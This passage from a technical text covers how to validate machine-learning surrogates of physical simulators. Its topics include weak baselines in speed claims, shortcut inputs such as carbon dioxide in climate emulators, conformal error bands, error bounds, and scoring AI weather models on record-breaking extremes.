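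The new benchmark also includes simple baselines. It scores the median conventional climate model 0 and a perfect match 1. On global surface temperature, a baseline that predicts no warming scores between −1.5 and −1.8, and a version of the linear method scores 0.3 to 0.4. A new emulator therefore has to beat a simple method that already beats the median climate model. Some of these scores are based on only 8 to 11 annual values, so Watson-Parris and colleagues resample whole years to get an uncertainty interval and treat differences between models smaller than that interval as ties.

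### Comparing speed with a good solver

A validator should also check whether the surrogate is faster than a coarser run of the simulator that is just as accurate. If it isn't, the surrogate is unnecessary.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. They set two rules for a fair comparison: compare at equal accuracy or equal running time, and use an efficient solver for the equation. The first rule matters because a conventional solver also gets faster when its user accepts a coarser answer. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. The papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

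They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and in seven the solver beat the network. One reported speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7. Another network, reported as 24 times faster, was actually 10 times slower. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple problems in one or two dimensions, so they do not represent the whole field. The review also left out weather and climate, so its 79% does not directly apply to those surrogates.

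Their second finding suggests that authors leave out negative results. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim then looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which learn a solution by penalising violations of the equations. Specialists know that these networks are slower than standard solvers for ordinary simulation. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned speed relative to a standard solver, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts in the first group. Part of that gap arises because a paper entered the first group only if it compared speeds somewhere. Stronger evidence is that only 7 of the 60 papers reported the comparison at all. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of bias rather than proof.

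Later reviews have mostly extended their argument. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) accepts the finding and calls for solvers configured for the specific problem. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) covers structural design and warns that its share of weak baselines cannot be compared with the 79% because the two audits selected and judged papers differently.

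In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the speedup in the original Fourier neural operator paper's showcase application fell from 440 times per query to about 1.5 times once they counted the computing needed to make the training data and train the network. In their own test on flow through porous material, a surrogate with an error below 1% had to answer more than 30,000 queries before it saved any computing. When they repeated one published method with its original code, the errors were 1.8 to 40 times those reported, but their version of the Fourier neural operator did better than the results in the original paper.

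### Carbon dioxide as a clock

A surrogate can pass a careful split, beat a simple baseline and still have learned the wrong relationship, if that relationship also holds in the test data. The best-known example in climate emulation is carbon dioxide. Its yearly average has risen throughout the training record, so each level occurs only once and identifies the year. The level was about 365 parts per million during the strong El Niño of 1997–98, so a network can learn that the tropical atmosphere is unusually warm at that level without learning how a warm Pacific heats it. Henn and colleagues gave this reason for excluding carbon dioxide, and every other human influence on the planet's heat balance, as an input to AIMIP.

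A network can also get the long-term warming trend from the same shortcut. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, ran ACE2's successor from 1940 with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level, while sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight followed the record. The model warmed only about half as much as ERA5 over 1980–2019. That is too little, because a warming ocean should heat the land through the air above it even if carbon dioxide doesn't change. Physics-based models reproduce the historical warming in such a run (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026, *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*). The held-out decade of 2001–2010 could not reveal the fault, because its carbon dioxide levels lie between those of the training years on either side, and a network that uses them as dates can interpolate.

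Removing the carbon dioxide input can also remove correct behavior. In the same test, the upper atmosphere stopped cooling. Cooling is the correct response to rising carbon dioxide, so the emulator had learned some real physics from that input. Sea temperature also has a trend and can act as a weaker clock, and some AIMIP entrants still underestimated the warming. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) took another approach. It ran a conventional model with carbon dioxide and sea temperature varying independently, then trained an emulator partly on the results, so that neither input could stand in for the other. This works only where a simulator can produce the combinations, and the emulator inherits that simulator's biases.

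Any input that identifies a case can cause the same harm. In an MRI dataset, it might be the scan date or a small offset in each head's position on the grid. A validator can look for such inputs by fixing or shuffling one input at a time and checking whether the output changes as much as physics predicts.

### Signs of overfitting for a reviewer

| Sign | Possible cause | What to request |
|---|---|---|
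| The score falls sharply when the split is by patient or date | The original split leaked | The grouped score as the main result |
| A model without the physically important inputs does nearly as well | Some input identifies the test cases | A new test with that input fixed or removed |
| Different random starting points give very different scores | The reported run was a lucky one | Scores for every run |
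| The paper describes no separate selection set | Developers tuned on the test set | The number of versions tried, and fresh test cases |
| The surrogate has no simple rival | The task may be easy | Scores for a linear model and a coarser simulator |

The third sign, sensitivity to the network's starting point, is easy to check. Lütjens and colleagues found that their network's results varied so much with its starting point that they averaged 20 runs each time. McGibbon and colleagues trained their emulator from four starting points and got comparable climates from all of them.

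A large gap between training and test error is the classic sign of overfitting, but it can also arise because the test period is harder to predict than the training period. Yermakov and colleagues trained an emulator on 1979–2008 without carbon dioxide as an input. Its error in annual global near-surface temperature was 0.10 K over those years and 0.40 K over 2015–2024, which were warmer than any training year. They then trained a second version with randomly chosen inputs hidden at each step, so that it could not rely on any single input. The test error fell to 0.27 K, even though this version fitted the training data less closely from one step to the next. This suggests that overfitting caused part of the original gap.

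A reviewer should also check which data were used to compute each loss curve. Yermakov and colleagues plot the training loss beside a one-step "validation" loss, which they say covers 1994 and 2014. Because 1994 is in the training period, the gap between the two curves probably understates the overfitting.

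## Putting bounds on the surrogate's error

A held-out test measures the surrogate's error on cases that a validator has already run, but the error budget needs a limit that also covers untested cases. Validators can derive that limit from worst-case analysis, the governing equations or the statistics of past errors.

| Source of the bound | What the validator must know | Where it becomes too loose or fails |
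|---|---|---|
| Nearby simulator runs | How fast the simulator's and surrogate's outputs can change | Many inputs, or sharp local changes |
| Formal verification | The network's weights, and a limit on the simulator's output over each region of inputs | Large networks, many inputs |
| Governing equations | Every equation and boundary condition, and how strongly the system amplifies errors | Near resonance, or over long simulations |
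| Past errors | Errors on independent cases like the future ones | Very high coverage, rare cases, new conditions |

### Worst-case bounds

Between inputs where a validator has compared the surrogate with the simulator, the error can change only as fast as the two outputs do. Let the simulator's output change by at most L_m per unit of input and the surrogate's by at most L_s. Mathematicians call these numbers Lipschitz constants. Near an input where the error was e, the error is then at most

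|e| + (L_m + L_s) × distance

If a validator checks head positions 5 mm apart along one axis of an MRI scanner, every position in between is within 2.5 mm of a checked one. If peak SAR changes by no more than 0.2 W/kg per millimetre in both the surrogate and the simulation, the surrogate's error at any position in between is at most 1 W/kg larger than at the nearest checked position, which may be acceptable. But a head can shift along three axes and rotate about each of them. A grid with 11 values for each of these six movements has about 1.8 million positions. At the 25 minutes per simulation that Brink and colleagues needed, checking them all would take 84 years for one head.

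Tighter bounds are available for smooth functions. Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, consider a surrogate that interpolates linearly between simulator runs. Its error is at most

(γ/2) h² + (√d γ/2)(k/σ) h²

Here h is the size of the largest cell between runs, d is the number of inputs, γ limits how fast the slope can change, and k/σ is large when cells are thin and stretched. For cells of the same shape, halving h divides the bound by four. Nobody knows γ for a real simulator. Chang and colleagues estimate it from nearby runs. This predicts typical errors better, but the true error can then exceed the bound. Outside the region that the runs surround, the bound also grows in proportion to the distance from that region.

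Formal verification software analyzes the network itself. It takes a box of inputs, computes limits on each unit in the first layer, and carries those limits through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval propagation, treats the units as unrelated. If two units both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0 but the computed limits are −1 and 1. Cutting the range of x into ten slices narrows the limits to ±0.1, but cutting each of six inputs into ten slices produces a million boxes. Better methods tighten the limits by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. Exact methods find the true limits but need much more computation.

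*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), a talk on research at Airbus, compared the running times of an approximate and an exact method on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Over 304,000 boxes, the approximate method took 7 to 15 minutes and proved the output stable in 70% to 84% of them, depending on the network. The exact method took 4 to 198 hours. Ducoffe put the size of engineering surrogates at about 50,000 parameters, whereas the climate emulator ClimaX has 108 million.

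An error bound over a box of inputs requires a limit on the simulator's output as well as the network's. For braking distance, the Airbus researchers used the fact that a faster aircraft needs more runway, so the simulated distance at a box's worst corner is an upper limit for the whole box. They trained a network whose output was guaranteed to increase with speed and to lie above these corner values. This network overestimates braking distance for every input in the domain, but its root-mean-square error was 445.7, against 3.3 for an ordinary network. Peak SAR does not simply rise or fall with head position, so this method cannot be used to validate the MRI surrogate.

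### Bounds from the governing equations

A validator who knows the equations can insert the surrogate's output into them and measure what is left over. This remainder, the residual, costs little to compute and requires no simulator run. Write the equation as Au = f, where u is the true solution, f is the source and A stands for the derivatives and material properties. If the surrogate predicts û, the residual is r = Aû − f. For a linear equation, subtracting gives A(û − u) = r, so the error obeys the same equation with the residual as its source. Hence

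‖û − u‖ ≤ C ‖r‖

The bars measure overall size, and C, the stability constant, is the largest factor by which the system can amplify a source. Mismatches at the boundary or the starting time add terms to the bound.

C can be very large. Take the vibration equation u″ + k²u = f on an interval of length π, with u fixed at zero at both ends. At k = 1.5, the error is at most 0.8 times the residual. At k = 1.99, close to a resonance at k = 2, it can be 25 times the residual. A residual small enough to guarantee an accurate solution at k = 1.5 may therefore not guarantee one at k = 1.99. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) warns of the same problem in systems near resonance and in nonlinear systems where errors accumulate over time.

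The residual must also be small everywhere, whereas training usually penalises it only at sampled points. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) therefore combines the stability constant with a formally verified limit on the residual over the whole domain. For nonlinear equations, *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) instead linearises the equations around the surrogate's prediction, solves the linearised equations once and uses the size of the correction as an error estimate. This works only if the prediction is close enough to the true solution, and the solve uses up some of the time the surrogate saved.

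Checking a surrogate against only one of several physical laws does not bound its error. Dulny and colleagues improved their MRI network by penalising magnetic fields with sources or sinks, but a field that is zero everywhere has no sources or sinks either. A surrogate trained on ERA5 does not approximate a simulator, so there is no complete set of equations to check it against.

### Split conformal prediction

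Conformal prediction needs neither equations nor weights, only errors on held-out cases. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, applied the common "split" version to surrogates of fluids, plasmas and weather. It has four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training or model selection.
2. Run the simulator and the surrogate on each, and record the error eᵢ = |mᵢ − sᵢ|.
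3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, report the band s ± q.

The simulator's value then falls inside the band with probability at least 1 − α, however bad the surrogate is, though the band is wide if the surrogate is bad. The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Under this assumption, the new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it has a k/(n + 1) chance of being among the k smallest.

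With 99 calibration runs, a 90% band uses the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. A 99% band uses the 99th smallest, which is the largest. A 99.9% band would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the only valid band is infinitely wide. A finite 99.9% band requires at least 999 runs.

The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, and one unlucky set can give a band that is too narrow. Stent and Boullé (2026), in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, show that for independent cases with continuously distributed scores, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 99 runs and a 90% target, its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. The 99% band from 99 runs has true coverage below 99% in 37%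 of calibration sets. A validator who wants to be 95% confident in the coverage needs about three times as many runs:

| Target coverage | Error used with 99 runs | Fewest runs for a finite band | Fewest runs for 95% confidence in the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90th smallest | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 95th smallest | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | Largest | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | None | 999 | 2,995 |

The last two columns apply when the band uses the largest error. The runs must be independent cases, so 99 slices from one head amount to roughly one run.

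### Overestimating on purpose

In many safety decisions, only errors in one direction matter. The validator can then replace the absolute error with the signed error, m − s, or the ratio, m/s, and rank these values in the same way to get a one-sided bound. If the chosen ratio is 1.18, multiplying the surrogate's prediction by 1.18 allows for the 15% shortfall in the earlier error budget. A similar multiplier can serve as a safety factor for patients.

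The Airbus study *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* defines a safe surrogate as one that overestimates the reference model with high probability, because a landing aid that underestimates braking distance could let an aircraft run off the runway. The researchers used 544,000 simulated landings for training, 181,000 for calibration and 181,000 for testing. An ordinary network had a mean squared error of 5.3 but underestimated the distance 55% of the time, about as expected for a network whose errors average zero. Penalising underestimates more heavily in training reduced the rate only to 53%.

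They then added the largest underestimate from the calibration set to every prediction. Because they had chosen this shift from the data, an ordinary confidence bound for a fixed surrogate no longer applied. They used Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed failure rate can fall short of the true one, to prove a bound that holds for every possible shift at once. The failure rate was at most 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the bound is wrong. The Beta distribution gives a tighter bound for the same data and confidence, about 1 in 8,700, because no calibration case remained above the shifted prediction.

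The shift raised the mean squared error to between 112 and 142 for networks trained with the usual losses. Adding an estimate of the eventual shift to the training loss reduced the error to 94, still about 18 times the unshifted network's error.

The 0.04% also depends on how the researchers drew the landings. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities want the test domain to be larger than the conditions an aircraft will meet. Easy or unrealistic cases can then dilute the dangerous ones. If one kind of difficult landing makes up 1% of the draws and contains all the failures, its failure rate could be as high as 4%.

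### What average coverage hides

A conformal band can cover 90% of cases overall and still miss the true value in every extreme case, so a validator who checks only average coverage would not detect the failure. Suppose 5% of cases are extremes and the band misses all of them. Overall coverage is still 90% if the band covers 94.7% of the rest, because 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 0.90.

*Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) notes that exact coverage for each kind of input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data. A finite calibration set cannot rule out a small group of inputs with huge errors, so an error band guaranteed to hold for every possible group would be too wide to use.

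Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested the 90% prediction bands of three leading weather ensembles, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS ENS, over 2022–2024. The raw bands usually contained the actual value less than 90% of the time, and did worse on extremes, defined as values above the 95th percentile for that place and date. A conformal correction brought average coverage almost exactly to 90%. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved but remained too low, and coverage of extreme rain barely improved.

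Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would show part of that shortfall. A forecaster who knows the local climate exactly, but nothing else, would give the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% band. That band contains the outcome on 90% of days but misses every day above the 95th percentile. A fairer test groups cases by the surrogate's prediction, which is also all that a user knows when deciding.

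A validator can calibrate each such group separately, but this takes more runs. If the dangerous group makes up 5% of cases, a 99% band for it needs 99 calibration runs from that group, which takes about 1,980 runs if cases are drawn at random. With a simulator, the validator can instead choose to run more cases from the dangerous group.

The band's width can also vary with the case. The basic method gives every forecast of a variable the same width, whether the day is calm or stormy. Dividing each error by the surrogate's uncertainty estimate, then multiplying the resulting bound by the estimate for the new case, keeps the average coverage guarantee and widens the band where the estimated uncertainty is higher. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) proposes a different method with case-dependent widths and reports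 narrower bands than conformal prediction in 230 of 284 comparisons. These comparisons favored the new method because they used the better of two versions each time and accepted coverage as low as 85%.

### Bands for whole fields

A surrogate often predicts millions of numbers at once. Gopakumar and colleagues calibrated an error band for each output cell separately, for up to 20 million cells, and obtained average coverage close to 90%. This method limits how often the true value falls outside any one cell's band, but not how many cells miss together. If each of 100 cells had 90% coverage and their errors were independent, all of them would be inside their bands in only 0.003% of cases, compared with 90% if the cells always missed together.

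Weather forecast errors are partly correlated across space and time. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, tested eight ways of building bands for temperature forecasts on a coarse global grid, with 730 days for calibration and 1,086 for testing. Bands calibrated cell by cell covered 89% to 90% of cases on average. But the daily share of the globe covered had 3 to 10 times the variance it would have if cells were independent, and on the worst 5% of days most methods covered at most 86% to 88% of the globe. In forecasts ten days ahead, a cell whose temperature fell outside its band one day had a 44% chance of doing so the next day, compared with 11% when Mariya shuffled the order of the days.

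Most of the extra variation came from days with large errors over much of the globe. The small neural network in the test forecast poorly, with no skill beyond about five days, but ECMWF's physics-based forecast showed the same pattern. For a heat warning, the error bands in neighbouring regions can therefore fail together, several days in a row.

One way to cover an entire field is to score each calibration run by its largest error anywhere in the field, relative to the typical error at that point. Ninety-nine runs are then enough for a 90% band around the whole field, but its width depends on the worst point. Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, found that such bands can be quite wide, and proposed sets that follow the main patterns in the errors. Stent and Boullé instead use a band that covers at least 90% of the points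 in at least 90% of cases. On two fluid-flow problems, an earlier method with the same aim produced bands 1.16 to 2.37 times as wide as theirs.

That relaxation is risky when the decision depends on a peak value, because the hottest spot in a head may lie in the uncovered tenth. The guarantee also applies only to the grid used for calibration. When Stent and Boullé ran a network that predicts flow through porous material directly on a finer grid than it was calibrated on, coverage fell to zero.

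If the decision depends on one number, the validator can avoid these difficulties by computing that number for each calibration run and calibrating the error bound on it directly. For the scanner, the number would be the ratio of simulated to predicted peak SAR, and for the dam, the total rainfall over the basin. Adding up the limits for separate cells would not give a valid 90% band for the total.

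### Rollouts

Rollouts raise a further problem. The surrogate learns from the simulator's states but then receives its own predictions, which follow a different distribution, as *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (2026) notes for an oil-reservoir surrogate. A band calibrated on single steps therefore loses its guarantee. Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, prove that coverage at step t is at least

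1 − α − d_TV

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the calibration and step-t distributions give to any event. At a distance of 0.3, a 90% band is sure of only 60% coverage, and at 0.9 the formula promises nothing. The distance is also hard to estimate for a field with thousands of values. Millard and colleagues propose using the band as an alarm instead: frequent misses at a given step show that the rollout has drifted.

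The better solution for rollouts of fixed length is to treat each whole rollout as one case. The validator runs the surrogate and the simulator to the end from the same n starting states, then calibrates the error band at step 60, for example, using the errors at step 60. Accumulated error then widens the band without invalidating it. Gopakumar and colleagues did this with a network that predicted waves in blocks of ten steps. The method requires one full-length simulator run per case. A 90% band on the mean climate of a 1,000-year rollout would need at least nine simulator runs of 1,000 years, after which there may be little reason to use the surrogate.

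### Does the guarantee survive new conditions?

Gopakumar and colleagues write that their bands hold even outside the training distribution, but the guarantee requires calibration cases from the new conditions. In one test, they trained networks on waves at one speed, calibrated the bands on simulations at half that speed, and then applied the networks to waves at the slower speed. Coverage of a 90% band was 89% to 90% for one of the networks.

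Without new calibration runs, coverage can drop severely. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size triples under the new conditions, a band calibrated at 90% covers only 42% of cases. A hospital that starts scanning children therefore needs simulations of children, even if it doesn't retrain the network. Retraining still helps, because calibration gives a badly fitting surrogate a wide band. On one plasma problem, calibration gave about 90% coverage both before and after Gopakumar and colleagues adapted the network to the new data, but the band was four times narrower afterwards.

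Weather forecasters have a further option because the truth arrives a few days later. Asch and colleagues adjust the padding c added to each side of a band as results come in. In its simplest form, the rule adds 0.9η to c after a miss and subtracts 0.1η after a hit, where η is a chosen step size, so one miss balances nine hits. Over T forecasts, the miss rate is then exactly

10% + (c_end − c_start)/(ηT)

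If η = 0.1 °C and the padding ended 2 °C wider after 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate would be 12%. The formula does not assume exchangeability, and average coverage in the tests came within one percentage point of the target within days.

This guarantee holds over the long run and offers little assurance about the next forecast. After 50 quiet days without a miss, the band is 5η narrower on each side, even though a heatwave may be about to start. The updates also need true values, so the rule cannot be used by the hospital, which cannot measure local SAR during a scan, or by the dam engineer, who cannot check a rainfall estimate for 2100.

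Mariya's results show why forecasters might want to adjust error bands continually. Bands calibrated on ECMWF's six-hour forecasts for 2017–2018 covered 88.6% of cases in 2019 and 86.4% in 2021, over a period when ECMWF upgraded its model several times. For forecasts up to a day ahead, continual adjustment led to an improvement of about 7% in a score that combines band width and misses.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

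Developers often estimate uncertainty from the spread of several predictions. A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different starting points. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with different random units switched off. Bayesian networks assign probabilities to the weights. Gaussian processes, a statistical form of interpolation, use assumptions about how smooth the function is to calculate a standard deviation at every input. All of these methods give bands that vary from case to case, and some give full probability distributions, but none guarantees coverage, meaning that the bands contain the correct value as often as stated.

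Gopakumar and colleagues measured the coverage of spread-based bands before and after conformal calibration at 90%:

| Surrogate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-state equation in one dimension | 97.5% | 90.9% |
| Waves | 4.5% | 90.3% |
| Fluid flow, conditions unlike training | 7.5% | 90.1% |
| Global weather | 71.2% | 89.9% |

Ensemble spread does not reveal mistakes that all the members make, which can happen because they usually share training data and design. Asch and colleagues point out that even infinitely many members would reproduce the model's distribution rather than the weather's. Bayesian methods can also fail because of a poor prior assumption about the weights or a rough approximation in the calculation.

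The ensemble's spread is still useful for ranking cases by difficulty. A validator can use it as the uncertainty estimate for each case and scale it with conformal prediction, as in the table's last column. For a region-wide heat warning, the ensemble also shows which places are likely to be hot together, which separate bands for each place cannot show.

### A surrogate inside a larger simulator

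Sometimes the surrogate replaces one part of a simulator and the rest of the program reacts to its output. An error then feeds back into the surrogate's next input. Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, derive a bound for surrogates of generators inside a power-grid simulator. Let ε be the largest error in the quantity that the surrogate passes to the grid, such as a current. If both simulations start from the same state, the error in the generator's state after time T is at most

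L K ε (e^{gT} − 1)/g

K measures how strongly the grid's voltages react to an error in the current, L measures how strongly the generator reacts to the voltages, and g is the rate at which existing errors grow. With L = 1, K = 0.5 and g = 0.5 per second, the error is at most 1.7ε after 2 seconds and 54ε after 8 seconds. The formula can also be rearranged to give the error that the surrogate may make if the whole simulation is to stay within a tolerance.

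Ellinas and colleagues added the same artificial error to the current in two simulated grids to separate the effect of the grid from that of the surrogate. The error peaked at 0.01995 in a strong grid and 0.01997 in a weak one, where the voltage reacts more to the current. The largest deviation in the simulation was 0.00775 in the strong grid and 0.01801 in the weak one, 2.3 times larger. A surrogate that passes in one grid may therefore fail in another.

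Ellinas and colleagues then tested neural networks trained to obey the generator's equations. The residual appeared in short bursts during rapid changes, while the error in the solution built up over time, so a small residual did not guarantee an accurate simulation. Searching for bad cases found larger errors than random testing did, mostly near the edges of the operating range. Each search was limited to 100 simulated trajectories per generator model, so the worst-case error could be larger than any it found. They consider the networks promising for restricted operating ranges but not yet as unrestricted replacements.

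NeuralGCM also places its network inside a conventional solver. If errors in such a model double every two days, a bound of this kind grows about 32-fold in ten days and about a billionfold in sixty. A bound on the network alone will therefore be far too loose for a long coupled run, so validating such a run requires testing the complete simulation.

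## Testing weather models on record-breaking extremes

Days hotter than any on record for a place are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. A conformal error band calibrated on ordinary days gives no guarantee for them, so a validator has to test the surrogate directly on record-breaking days. A study published in April 2026 found that AI models forecast records worse than a physics-based model, but two studies that October found that AI ensembles mostly forecast them better. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of score and reference data.

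### Larger errors on larger records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that each give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. A record was any value more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave can contribute thousands of records.

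Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On records alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate. HRES has no such cap because it solves physical equations, which still hold when a record is broken. The results for 2018 were similar.

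### Why scoring only the records misleads

Scoring forecasts only on days when records occur favors forecasters who predict records too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose each of 100 days has a 10% chance of a record, and ten records occur. A forecaster who announces a record every day gets a perfect score on those ten days, because the 90 false alarms aren't counted, while a forecaster who states the true 10% chance every day scores worse. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases where HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors.

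Selecting records also makes a perfect forecast look biased. Let Y be the temperature anomaly, the difference from normal for the date. Split it into a part S that a forecaster could know in advance and a part N that nobody could:

Y = S + N

The best possible mean forecast is S. If S and N are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then on days when the anomaly turns out to be y, the average forecast is

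E[S | Y = y] = y × Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(N))

Suppose a temperature anomaly is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, which are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. A perfect mean forecast then predicts 5 °C on average when the anomaly is 10 °C, and 6 °C when it is 12 °C. The shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, although nothing caps the forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version that does not need bell curves. GraphCast and similar models are trained on squared error, so they also forecast the mean, and a growing shortfall does not by itself show that they cannot extrapolate.

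This effect is smaller when the weather is more predictable. If anomalies have a standard deviation of 4 °C and two-day forecasts have errors of 1 °C, 15/16 of the variance is predictable. A perfect mean forecast then falls 0.75 °C short of a 12 °C anomaly on average. Selection should therefore distort results most at long lead times, but Zhang and colleagues found the AI models furthest behind at short lead times.

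Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison with HRES was also unfair because HRES is a single physical simulation, which can overshoot or miss an extreme, while a mean forecast is smooth by design. They say that selecting observed records favours the single simulation, but it does not in the simple model above, where a single run is S plus its own independent noise. On days when the anomaly is 10 °C, both forecasts average 5 °C, and the extra noise makes the single run's typical error larger. If S, N and the run's own noise each have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the root-mean-square error is 5.4 °C for the mean forecast and 6.2 °C for the single run.

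HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecasts were above the ECMWF ensemble mean for more than 80% of heat records in 2022, whereas a random draw from a well-calibrated ensemble would be above it about half the time. One likely reason is that HRES ran on a finer grid than the ensemble that year. Another is the data researchers use as ground truth.

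### The reference data can decide the winner

Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives their two-day errors on records that occurred in ERA5:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF's analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF's analysis (m/s) |
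|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, each kind of model beats the other when tested against the dataset it was built on. The ranking also changes with the dataset for temperature on ordinary days, so the change does not measure skill at extremes. For wind, HRES has the smallest error against both datasets, which is better evidence of a real weakness in the AI models.

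The April finding partly holds. Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and the operational AI models against ECMWF's analysis alone, and HRES still did better on record-breaking extremes. It beat even the operational version of GraphCast, which should have had an advantage because it had been fine-tuned on that analysis for 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

The two datasets also differ on which events were records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The analysis has a finer grid and comes from a newer version of the forecasting system, so it differs from ERA5 most visibly over mountains and coasts. An event can therefore count as a record in one dataset because of differences between the model versions.

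### Scores that keep the false alarms

A proper score is one that is best, on average, when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The Brier score is the simplest for a yes-or-no event. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. When the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. Over the 100 days above, the forecaster who says 10% averages 0.09 and the one who always announces a record averages 0.90. A forecaster who never expects a record averages 0.10. That is close to the honest forecaster's score, so researchers report the relative improvement, here 10%.

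The Brier score ignores how far a threshold is passed. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) includes it. It raises every value below the threshold t to t, using v(x) = max(x, t), and then applies the ordinary CRPS:

E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|

where X and X′ are ensemble members and y is the observed value. Suppose the record is 40 °C and the day will reach either 38 °C or 42 °C with even odds. An ensemble with half its members at each value scores 0.5 whatever happens. An ensemble with every member at 42 °C scores 0 if the record falls and 2 if it does not, for an average of 1, and an ensemble with every member at 38 °C also averages 1. False alarms and misses both count.

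Clipping at the threshold discards everything below it, so a validator still needs the ordinary CRPS for the rest of the distribution. The threshold must also come from historical data, because choosing the threshold or the cases after seeing the outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues used these scores to compare ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely issue raw output. They tested forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead, against ECMWF's analysis. Records were again relative to ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, this time also separated by hour of the day. The Brier scores and the last column are for forecasts 72 hours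 ahead, and the share of missed records is a range over all lead times.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score on records | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | Reference | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
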